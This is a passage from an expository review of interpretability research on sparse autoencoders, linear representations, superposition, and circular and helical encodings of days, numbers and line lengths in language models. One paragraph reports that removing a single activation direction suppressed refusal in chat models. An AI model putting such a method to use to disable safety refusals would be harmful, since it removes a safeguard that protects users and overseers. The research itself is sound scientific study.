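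The judge's accuracy was about 20% higher for SAE edits than for rewritten queries when the cosine similarity between the old and new queries was 0.75. The experiment used only features with very good labels. When the researchers adjusted whole feature families, SAE edits did better than rewriting only if they turned the families down.

The arithmetic of search explains much of the success. If every paper's embedding p has length 1, adding s·d to a query q changes the score of each paper to

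(q + s·d) · p = q · p + s(d · p)

The edit therefore gives each paper a bonus in proportion to its reading on the feature's direction. If papers with high readings share the topic named by the label, more papers on that topic must appear. The finding is good evidence that the labels are right and that one direction can adjust one aspect of a query. It doesn't depend on a generator's ability to write fluent text, because every search result is a real paper.

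### Features as a search vocabulary

Dense retrievers are trained to give similar embeddings to a question and the passages that answer it. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on the embeddings that one such model, SimLM, gives to 8.8 million web passages and half a million queries. The dictionary had 32 times as many features as the embeddings have dimensions.

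They tested what an SAE loses by searching with the reconstructions. Their main measure was 1 divided by the rank of the first correct passage, or zero if none was in the top ten, averaged over queries. SimLM scored 0.411 with the original embeddings, 0.328 with reconstructions from 32 features and 0.371 with 128. However, the features became less clear as more of them were active. Given nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't, GPT-4.1 mini found the odd one out 86% of the time at 32 features and 76% at 128, compared with 10% for guessing.

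Annotators could also identify a passage from the labels and strengths of its active features, picking it out of ten passages in 94% of 600 cases. The other nine were random, so this result shows that the labels convey what a passage is about, but not whether they capture its finer details.

Park and colleagues then treated features as if they were words and built a search index from them. They used BM25, the standard formula for keyword search, which scores a document by the query words it contains. Rare words count for more, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and the score is corrected for document length. With about 65 features per passage, BM25 scored 0.368 on features, compared with 0.183 on ordinary words. The feature index could match a question about the "womb" to a passage about the "uterus". These readable features still did worse than SimLM itself, which scored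 0.411.

Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, did better by applying the SAE earlier. They trained it on general web text only, using a retriever's final activations for each token, taken before the model condenses them into an embedding. The SAE had 32,768 features, with 16 active per token. For each document, they summed each feature's strengths over all tokens, took the square root and applied BM25. The table gives average scores on BEIR, a collection of 15 search datasets. Scores are higher when relevant documents are placed near the top, and the maximum is 1.

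| Model | Its usual scoring | BM25 on SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever (one vector per text) | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic (one vector per text) | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 0.547 | 0.500 |

BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419. The same method applied to BERT, a language model not trained for retrieval, scored only 0.245, so the useful features seem to come from retrieval training.

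The difference was much larger on LIMIT, a test designed to be easy for keyword search and hard for models that represent each text as a single vector. Contriever's usual scoring placed 2.7% of the relevant documents in the top 20, compared with 51% for its SAE features. Clavié and colleagues conclude that retrievers learn more than their scoring method can express. But the SAE method bypasses the single embedding as well as the usual scoring, so the missing information may have been lost when the model condensed its activations into that embedding.

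BM25 suits these features because, as with words, a few are very common and many are rare. About a third of the features respond to a particular word, such as "bridge", in any context. Another tenth cover close synonyms, such as "buy" and "purchase", and the rest cover broad topics, such as archaeology.

Jiang and colleagues also start from tokens, but they aim to analyse collections of text. They run each document through Llama 3.3 70B, apply an SAE with 65,536 features to the model's activations, and keep each feature's highest strength anywhere in the document. In the earlier example of the number "two", this maximum would be 4, whereas the average was 0.04. The resulting "SAE embedding" has one coordinate per feature, and nearly all the features have labels.

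The researchers compare two collections by looking for features that appear in more documents of one than of the other. In replies to 1,000 chat prompts, this suggested that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than nine other models, and a language model judge confirmed a difference of 20 percentage points. For comparisons among many models, the method used 3.5 million language model tokens, while two methods that used only a language model needed 25 to 28 million. The researchers also hid ten texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the patterns, but a language model asked to find correlations found them only for some orderings of the same texts.

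*Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* applies TopK SAEs to sentence embedding models such as E5 and reports features that match semantic, syntactic and pragmatic categories.

### Which features serve both images and text?

*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su et al., 2025) found that a single SAE feature rarely responds to both photographs of something, such as a surfboard, and the word for it, even though CLIP, one of the models studied, is trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The researchers trained SAEs on 600,000 embeddings of captioned photographs from each of four models, CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. For each feature, they computed the share of its average strength that came from images. This share was near one half for some features, but near 0 or 1 for most.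 When features were weighted by how much they contribute, those that respond only to images or only to text made up almost all of the total.

Many SAE features are active for only images or only text, partly because image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space. Some of the strongest features distinguish the two regions. Many others are active for only one type of embedding even though their directions hardly distinguish images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the step in which the SAE discards weak readings. Suppose readings on a "surfboard" direction reach 0.28 for photographs of surfboards and 0.32 for captions about them, and the SAE keeps only readings above 0.3. The feature will then be active only for captions, although the direction carries nearly the same information for both.

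The link between pictures and words therefore runs mostly through pairs of features. The researchers measured it with a "bridge score". For feature i on an image and feature j on its caption, they average the product of the two strengths over matching pairs, and multiply by the cosine between the directions:

Bᵢⱼ = average(zᵢ(image) × zⱼ(caption)) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

A high score means that the features are active together on matching inputs and point in similar directions. For example, one visual feature for surfboards was linked to a cluster of text features for related descriptions.

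Common features were much more consistent across training runs than rare ones. Across five SAEs trained on the same SigLIP2 embeddings from different random starting points, the average cosine between matched features was only 0.16. But among the 512 of 4,096 features that accounted for about 99% of the total strength, the average was 0.92. Common features such as "red" or "two women" appeared in every SAE, while rare ones such as "yaks" could make sense in one SAE and have no counterpart in another.

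In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) used activations for small image patches instead of whole-image embeddings. In CLIP, they found a feature for Brazil that was active on the flag, Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not on Machu Picchu. Another feature responded to accidents in both photographs and cartoons. They found no equivalents in DINOv2, which was trained only on images, and attributed the difference to CLIP's training on language. This explanation is likely but not established, because the examples are hand-picked and the two models were also trained on different images.

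They also tested features by editing them. When they turned down a "blue feathers" feature in a picture of a blue jay, a classifier's output changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Turning down "sand" in a beach scene made another classifier label the sandy areas as earth or water, with little effect on the rest of the picture.

### What a successful edit establishes

These edits are better evidence than labels alone. A direction might have high readings on nautical sentences only because it tracks something that often accompanies them, so adding it may not produce ships. If it does produce ships, the generator decodes that direction as nautical content, at least from that starting sentence and with that step size. For a concept to be a direction in the full sense, the same vector should work from most starting points, its effect should grow with the step size,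 and unrelated content should stay the same. Nearly all of Lee's published edits start from the same passage about his research, so they can't show that a direction works from most starting points. He also gave no success rate, and his comparison shows that unrelated content often changes.

The edits also provide little evidence about the points between two inputs. An edit starts from a real embedding and changes one feature, usually to a strength at which it is plainly present. Lee's published edits used strengths from 1 to 2. But moving halfway towards an unrelated sentence changes every feature on which the two sentences differ. If each sentence has 32 active features and they share none, the midpoint combines 64 features at half strength, plus half of what the SAE failed to explain in each sentence.

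Lee's combined edits come closer to this situation. He strengthened features for historical analysis, baking and sailing together, and the generator wrote about Atlantic shipwrecks, cake decorations and "the craft of sailing and vanilla". Evidently, several features can be added to one embedding and still show up in the text, but he had set them high enough to be noticed. Edits with the French feature at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 would test weaker strengths. The resulting embeddings lie on a straight line, but the one at the far end may not match the embedding of any real French sentence.

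## What does it mean that concepts are directions, and what supports it?

An SAE measures features with dot products and rebuilds the vector by adding directions. The term "linear representation hypothesis" can refer to the claim that features can be measured this way, the claim that vectors are sums of feature directions, or several other claims. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that they didn't use it consistently.

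### Four versions of the hypothesis

In the oldest version of this idea, word pairs with the same relationship differ by the same vector, as in Mikolov and colleagues' example of "king" and "queen". Adding that vector should turn any word for men into the matching word for women. This works better for some pairs than others. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, completed 75% of analogies in early tests but fewer than 30% in a larger test from 2016.

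In the readout version, a concept is linear if a probe can measure it. The probe learns a vector of weights w and a constant b from labelled examples, then computes w · h + b for each new vector h. The offsets between paired examples don't have to be constant. Suppose two English sentences lie at (−1, 3) and (−1, −2), and their French translations at (1, −4) and (1, 6). A probe that uses only the first coordinate separates the languages perfectly, but the offsets from English to French are (2, −7) and (2, 8), which point in nearly opposite directions.

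In the additive version, which Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022 and SAEs assume, the whole activation vector is a sum of scaled directions, one for each concept. This makes offsets constant, because raising one concept's strength by 1 while holding the others fixed always adds the same vector. But a probe can't always recover every concept's strength, because some combinations cancel out. For example, equal amounts of three directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane add up to zero.

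In the subspace version, a concept may need a plane or a larger flat space instead of a single line. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

Smith (2024) distinguished a strong hypothesis, that all features are single directions, from a weak one, that some are. The circular representation of weekdays is a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. The weak hypothesis is almost impossible to refute, because it allows for features that aren't single directions. Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing one concept at a time, and fixing the model, the layer, the data and the acceptable error in advance.

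### Why a probe is not an offset

Software stores both probes and offsets as lists of numbers with one entry per dimension, and researchers often compare them or use one in place of the other. Yao, Li and Liu point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) that probes and offsets behave differently when the coordinates change.

Suppose the offset for a concept is v = (1, 1) and the probe is w = (1, 1). Now multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 10, and adjust the later weights that read it so that the model's output stays the same. The offset becomes (10, 1). To give the same readings as before, the probe has to become (0.1, 1). The dot product of the two is still 2, but their cosine has fallen from 1 to 0.2. In general, if a matrix A changes every activation h to Ah, then

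v becomes Av, and w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw

The cosine between a probe and an offset depends on the coordinates, so it is informative about the model only if we have a reason to prefer one set of coordinates. For some parts of a language model, we have no such reason. Attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, takes dot products between two sets of vectors called queries and keys. Any invertible change to the keys can be cancelled by a compensating change to the queries, leaving the model's behaviour the same. Rotations, reflections and uniform rescalings preserve the cosines between keys, but other changes of this kind don't. Yao and colleagues note that none of these changes affects the vectors that pass from layer to layer, so they give no reason to doubt cosines measured there.

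Probes and offsets can also differ when the coordinates are fixed. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate a feature's representation vector, which the network adds when the feature is present, from its probe vector, which reads the feature's strength. They illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". If the representation vectors are (1, 0) for cat and (0.6, 0.8) for happy, with a cosine of 0.6, the probe (1, −0.75) reads cat exactly, because its dot product is 1 with the cat vector and 0 with the happy vector. The probe for happy is (0, 1.25).

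A good probe can be a bad steering vector. Adding the cat representation vector raises the cat reading by 1 and doesn't change the happy reading, whereas adding the cat probe raises the cat reading by about 1.56 but lowers the happy reading by 0.94. In an SAE, the encoder row corresponds to the probe and the dictionary direction to the representation vector, and Garg and colleagues argue that it's a mistake to ask which of the two is the feature's "true" direction.

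### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for a way of measuring angles under which offsets and probes agree. They worked with the last layer, where a language model scores each possible next token by the dot product of a context vector and a token vector. Only these dot products affect the prediction, so we could transform all the token vectors and make a compensating change to the context vectors without changing the predictions. Such a transformation can change the ordinary angle between two token offsets, so that angle is partly arbitrary.

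They settled on angles by appealing to meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) puts the definition, intervening on one doesn't affect the distribution of the other. Language and gender are an example, since we can change "king" to "queen", to the French "roi", or to "reine", which changes both. Park and colleagues require separable concepts to be at right angles. The measure that they use in place of the dot product is the causal inner product, which *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) writes as

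⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b

Here C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula amounts to dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before taking the dot product. Suppose the standard deviations are 10 and 1. The offsets (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98. After the division they are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

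The same matrix converts between the two kinds of vector. Multiplying the offset from "king" to "queen" by C⁻¹ gives a vector that makes words for women more likely when added to a context's vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a change of coordinates that puts contexts and tokens in the same space without changing the model's output.

Park and colleagues tested whether concepts are directions in Llama 2, an open model from 2023, using word pairs for 27 concepts. Gender, translation, plurality and the relation of a country to its capital had consistent directions, but the relation of a part to its whole didn't. Concepts that can vary independently had nearly orthogonal directions, as intended.

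The orthogonality is weak evidence. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found it "practically everywhere", including in places where it shouldn't occur. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular anyway, and dividing out the spread of the vocabulary can bring them even closer to perpendicular. Their criticism also covers a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and tests it on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3. Garg and colleagues prove that linear storage doesn't require right angles between representation vectors. The vectors can all point in nearly the same direction and still be readable, provided that each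 probe is nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors and that the vectors can be long enough.

Better evidence is that different word pairs for the same concept have offsets in similar directions. Unrelated offsets would have cosines near zero, so chance can't explain why the gender offsets point in similar directions.

### Why training might produce directions

For word vectors there is a fairly complete explanation. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn only from how often words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on a proof that, given enough dimensions, these methods learn vectors for which

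w_i · w_j ≈ log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur close together, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. The right-hand side is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and about 2.3 if they do so ten times as often.

To see what this implies for offsets, take any third word c and subtract the equation for "king" from the one for "queen". The frequency of c cancels, which leaves

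(w_queen − w_king) · w_c ≈ log( P(c near "queen") / P(c near "king") )

Suppose "her" is eight times as common near "queen" as near "king", and eight times as common near "woman" as near "man". Then the offset from "king" to "queen" and the offset from "man" to "woman" have the same dot product with the vector for "her". If the ratios match for every other word too, the two offsets have the same dot product with every word vector, so they must be the same vector. The offset is constant, then, when each ratio depends only on the genders of the two words. This is only roughly true of real text, which may be why so many analogies fail.

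The derivation also explains why analogies still worked when Chiang and colleagues (2020) removed every sentence that contained both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". The offset depends on thousands of other words, so removing those sentences changes it little.

Karkada and colleagues extend the account to quantities such as dates. They found that how often two years occur together depends mainly on the gap between them, falling roughly exponentially as the gap grows. They prove that the vectors for the years must then lie on a curve whose coordinates rise and fall like waves, and that the slowest waves are the largest. A linear probe can still recover the year because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. With r waves, the bound on the probe's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map. A linear probe can therefore read a quantity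 even when its representation is spread across several directions.

The arguments for language models are similar but less complete. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, assume that each token is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and that a context settles some of them and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a", for instance, settles royalty but not gender. Writing f(x) for the context's vector and g for a token's, the model's scoring rule gives

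log( p(queen | x) / p(king | x) ) = f(x) · (g(queen) − g(king))

Some contexts leave gender open. If the odds of a female word to a male one are the same in all of them, whatever the other concepts are, then "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" have the same dot product with each context's vector. The two offsets therefore match, at least in the part of the space that these context vectors span. This condition holds if concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues concede that it's restrictive for real language.

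Their other argument is about contexts that do settle gender. After "She was crowned", the probability of "king" should be close to 0. For the ratio above to approach its limit, the dot product has to keep growing during training. In problems of this kind, gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps, gradually turns the offset towards the direction that separates the two groups of contexts by the widest margin. That direction is the same for every pair of words that differ only in gender. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified piece of the training problem with one concept. In support of the earlier argument about odds, Thrampoulidis (2024) shows in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* that, when the context vectors are fixed, gradient descent selects weights that make the differences between the scores of possible next tokens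 equal to their log-odds.

In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies among them, Jiang and colleagues found average cosines of 0.97 or more between offsets for the same concept. They then compared token offsets in Llama 2 with differences between passages and their translations. The difference between French and Spanish passages matched related token concepts better than unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. This pattern would be expected if the theory describes one of several influences on the representations.

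More seriously, both arguments about next-token prediction apply only to the last layer, directly before the model scores tokens. Lee and colleagues report that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers and that several counterexamples come from the last layer, a mismatch they list as an open problem. Training data may be part of the answer. Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the vector for an object, such as a capital, from the vector for its country, using one matrix for all countries. This worked in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose members often occur together in the training data, but not for rarer ones, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive. This fits the co-occurrence account, but so far it's only a correlation.

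### How many features fit

The theories above explain why a concept might have a direction, but not how a network fits in more concepts than it has dimensions. One explanation is superposition, in which the directions overlap. Most of the experimental evidence for it comes from toy models, such as Elhage and colleagues' networks that arranged five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also trained a small network to compute absolute values with features in superposition, which showed that networks can calculate with overlapping features as well as store them.

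*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used larger toy models with 1,000 features. The models stored each feature either almost fully or barely at all, with a vector length close to 1 or 0, and were more likely to store frequent features. Changing the weight decay, a training setting that discourages large weights, changed the degree of superposition. A real model's degree of superposition may therefore depend on how its developers trained it, as well as on how many concepts its data contain.

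Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a network needs to store m features if at most k are active at once. The answer depends on how the features have to be read. If any method of decoding is allowed, classical results show that a number of dimensions proportional to

k log(m/k)

is enough. If a linear probe has to read each feature to within a fixed error, Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions must grow at least in proportion to (k² / log k) · log(m/k), and that a number proportional to k² log m is enough. Doubling the number of active features then roughly quadruples the dimensions needed, instead of roughly doubling them.

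The square comes from interference. Suppose each feature's probe is the same as its direction, and no two directions have a cosine above μ. Each other active feature, at strength 1, can shift a reading by up to μ, so k of them can shift it by kμ. To keep the error below ε, the cosines must be below ε/k. Random directions satisfy this in about 4 ln(m)/μ² dimensions, which works out to

d ≈ 4k² ln(m) / ε²

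For a million features, 10 active at once and an error below 0.5, the formula gives about 22,000 dimensions. With 20 active, it gives about 88,000, far more than the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3. Going from a million features to a billion raises the requirement by only 50%. The total number of concepts therefore constrains a model much less than the number active at once.

The figures are sufficient for one simple construction, but they are not minimums. They are also large enough to cover the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. For typical inputs the errors partly cancel, and their sum grows with √k instead of k, so a network that can tolerate occasional misreadings may need far fewer dimensions.

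The result is also relevant to SAEs because an SAE's encoder is a linear probe with an added constant and a nonlinear step, and these additions don't significantly increase the number of features that fit. If a model stores features too densely for a linear probe to read, a slower search might recover them where the encoder fails, as it did for two of the three directions in the plane.

### What probes have read

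A probe can always fit its training examples if it has enough coordinates. Karkada and colleagues show this for a probe that predicts the year from word vectors. When the number of coordinates reached the number of training examples, the training error quickly vanished, while the error on new examples peaked. The results that count are therefore those on new examples.

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes could read the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books from the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia, two families of open language models. The activations do contain this information, but producing it takes no elaborate processing. Karkada and colleagues have since obtained similar readings from simple word vectors trained on Wikipedia, which have no layers and learn only from nearby pairs of words. The probes' success therefore doesn't by itself show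 that the models learned something like a map and a timeline. It also doesn't show that latitude is a single direction, since the word vectors vary in waves with latitude as well.

How well a linear probe detects a concept can depend on how the concept is defined. Researchers trained a small GPT model on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which Black and White take turns placing discs, and tested whether its activations contained the state of the board. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were only 62% to 75% accurate, which suggested that the network stored the board in a non-linear form. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's. According to Lee and colleagues, accuracy reached 99% in the fourth layer.

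The gap is large even though both descriptions carry the same information once we know whose turn it is. Suppose the network has a direction with a reading of +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then reads +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Averaged over the game, its reading is about zero, which is of little use to a linear probe for "black". A non-linear probe can identify the colour by combining the reading with whose turn it is.

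A linear probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong concept. In the Othello case, this helps the hypothesis that concepts are directions, but it weakens the hypothesis in general because researchers can always try another definition after a failure. Choosing the concept in advance, as Lee and colleagues recommend, would prevent this, but it would also mean recording the first Othello result as a failure.

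Some studies have found linear representations of concepts that are harder to define, such as truth and sentiment. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that true and false statements were linearly separable in language models' activations, most clearly in the middle layers. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found a direction for sentiment in film reviews, and Nguyen and Leng (2025) reported linear representations of truthfulness and honesty in three sizes of Llama 2. A probe trained to detect truth might instead respond to something correlated with it, such as how often people repeat a statement. Testing the probe on a dataset without that correlation would help, but passing the test wouldn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

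### From reading a concept to causing it

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activation and see what happens to the output. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) describes an early way to do this with probes. The probes find planes that separate words inside a relative clause, such as "that the boys saw", from words outside one. The method then moves a word's vector across these planes without changing the rest of the vector. If the model uses this information to choose between "is" and "are", its prediction should shift.

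The table lists some of the results that Lee and colleagues collect, most of them on models that are now several generations old.

| Concept | Year | Model | Evidence | Layers with the clearest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude, release dates | 2024 | Llama 2, Pythia | Probe | Levels off about halfway |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 2024 | GPT-2 small, Pythia | Probe and steering | Middle |
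| Golden Gate Bridge | 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | SAE feature and steering | Middle (only layer studied) |
| Liberal or conservative perspective | 2025 | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B | Probe and steering | Middle |
| Refusal, flattery, truthfulness and three others | 2025 | Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 2 13B | Probe and steering | 15th of 28 in one model |

The results for place and time show that a concept can be read from a model's activations. The results for sentiment and political perspective show this too, and also that changing the activations along the concept's direction affects the output. The 2025 studies extend steering to more concepts, but mostly in models of similar size.

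In the best-known case of steering with an SAE, Templeton and colleagues (2024) increased the strength of a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's replies turned towards the bridge. This shows that the later layers respond to the direction as expected, but not that the model relies on the feature when it mentions the bridge in an ordinary conversation, because a large increase may have effects that the feature doesn't have at its usual strength. To test whether the model relies on it, researchers would have to remove the direction while the model processes text about the bridge and check whether it can still identify the subject. Stevens and colleagues' "blue feathers" edit came closer to such a test because it weakened a feature that was already present in the picture.

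Arditi and colleagues (2024) tested refusal in chat models by taking the difference between two average activations, then either adding this vector to activations or removing its direction from them. Adding the vector induced refusal and removing its direction suppressed it, so they concluded that a single direction controls refusal. Yao and colleagues object that the two experiments test different claims. The effect of adding the vector depends partly on its length, whereas removing its direction depends only on the line along which it points. The conclusion that a single direction controls refusal is therefore stronger than either experiment supports.

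Later work also suggests that the picture of a single direction is too simple. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues studied cones of refusal directions, each containing a range of directions. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that a quantity can be readable near any given point even though the representation curves. In that case, a steering vector estimated from one group of inputs may point the wrong way for another.

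## Which concepts are not single directions?

Most known exceptions are concepts with many values in a fixed order, such as days, dates and numbers. A single direction could represent "is Monday", but not the repeating order of the days, in which Monday follows Sunday.

### Weekdays and months in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for representations that need more than one dimension and can't be split into simpler parts. For example, they would count latitude and longitude as two separate features if the two varied independently. They would also count features that never occur together, such as different breeds of dog, as separate.

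Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for concepts that are not single directions. An SAE that covered a plane with very few directions would have to combine them for nearly every point. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so training tends to place many directions in the plane, with high cosine similarity between neighbours. They therefore grouped dictionary directions by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In the smallest GPT-2 model, one group placed the days of the week in a circle in calendar order, and other groups did the same for months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, also had circles for days and months.

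On a circle of radius 1, with Monday as day 0, day k lies at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point 154 degrees apart, so no fixed vector represents "one day later". Instead, a rotation by 51 degrees moves each day to the next.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it also has the circles.

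In Mistral and Llama, they then moved the starting day's activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside Mistral's circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

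The interventions show that later layers read the starting day from the plane, but not that the model finds the answer by rotating the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition instead. For six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps rather than every 12, which suits decimal numbers.

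The usual reply is that a circle is still linear in an important sense, because it lies in a plane. A linear probe can pick out any single day. For example, the dot product with Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days. The activation can also still be a sum of vectors, one of which lies in that plane and represents the weekday. Engels and colleagues accept this and reject only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

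If we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the best linear probe on the plane explains only about two-thirds of the variance in the number, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that Mistral's circles also bend through a third dimension.

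### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Another reply is that "day of the week" is seven concepts, each with its own direction. This is less plausible if the circle is continuous, with late Monday evening somewhere between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of continuity in Mistral, where the phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

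Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this with clock times in Llama 3.1 8B. They found the same kind of shift, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Weather phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts about as large as clock times did. Nearly all the variation with clock time lay outside the plane of the circle.

The model also completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along the part of the early-to-late direction outside the circle changed the predicted time by one to two hours.

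When a sentence was uncertain between two weekdays, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed near one day's angle on the circle of weekdays rather than falling between the two. They moved towards the centre of the circle as the odds became more even. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They note that weekdays are discrete, so the result may not apply to continuous concepts such as colour.

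The finding makes it more reasonable to treat the days as seven concepts. But from superposition alone, we would expect their directions to be nearly perpendicular, and they instead lie near one plane in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues' account of how often words occur together may explain the order.

### Numbers as helices

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-J, the activations for numbers had strong components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 steps. They also had a component that grew steadily with the number. The researchers combined these in one formula for the activation of the number a:

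h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

C is a matrix of fitted weights. The four pairs of waves have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle would make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, so the researchers call this version with four circles a generalised helix. For the number 27, the wave with period 2 encodes that it is odd, and the waves with period 10 encode its last digit, 7. The line and the slowest waves give its approximate size.

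To test the formula, they ran GPT-J on a sum, replaced the activation of the first number with the formula's value for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The average rise was 7.21 with the helix formula, compared with 8.34 with the real activation for the new number, 6.13 with the nine principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), and 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the formula's success.

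However, the helix formula evidently leaves out some of the information about numbers in the activations. It did worse than the principal components when the model had to divide by 5 and round down, multiply by 1.5, or solve x − a = 0.

Like the circle, the helix lies in a small linear subspace, here of at most nine dimensions. Some concepts have single directions within it. Evenness does, because cos(2πa/2) is 1 when a is even and −1 when a is odd. We could also call each wave a feature with its own direction, which would make the helix an ordinary sum of features, but we would then have to give up the claim that the directions match concepts people have, since few people would name "the cosine of the number with period 10" as a concept.

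### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, handles text with a fixed line width. To predict a line break, the model has to track how many characters have appeared since the last one, although it receives only tokens. A linear probe after the second layer predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect.

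The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation takes six dimensions. A probe can still read the count, just as a probe could read the year from the curve in Karkada and colleagues' word vectors. Ten learned features together cover the curve. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and two are active at once for most counts.

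The model uses this curve. Removing its main dimensions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In one example, replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, within the six dimensions alone, changed whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve works better than a line here. If 150 counts lay along one direction, either the largest would need very long vectors or neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. Long vectors don't help much, because the model repeatedly rescales its activations to a standard length. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without longer vectors.

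The other reason for the curves is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. If both were stored along a single direction, their product would grow with each of them and would not peak where they match. With curves, the model can rotate one to line up with the other. One attention head (a unit that passes information between tokens) does this, matching each count with a slightly larger line width. The rotation raises the cosine between matching vectors from about 0.25 to almost 1, which signals that the end of the line is near.

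### How cosine similarity can measure distance along a curve

Modell and colleagues offer a general theory of such curves, which the literature calls representation manifolds. They keep the additive picture but let each feature's direction vary:

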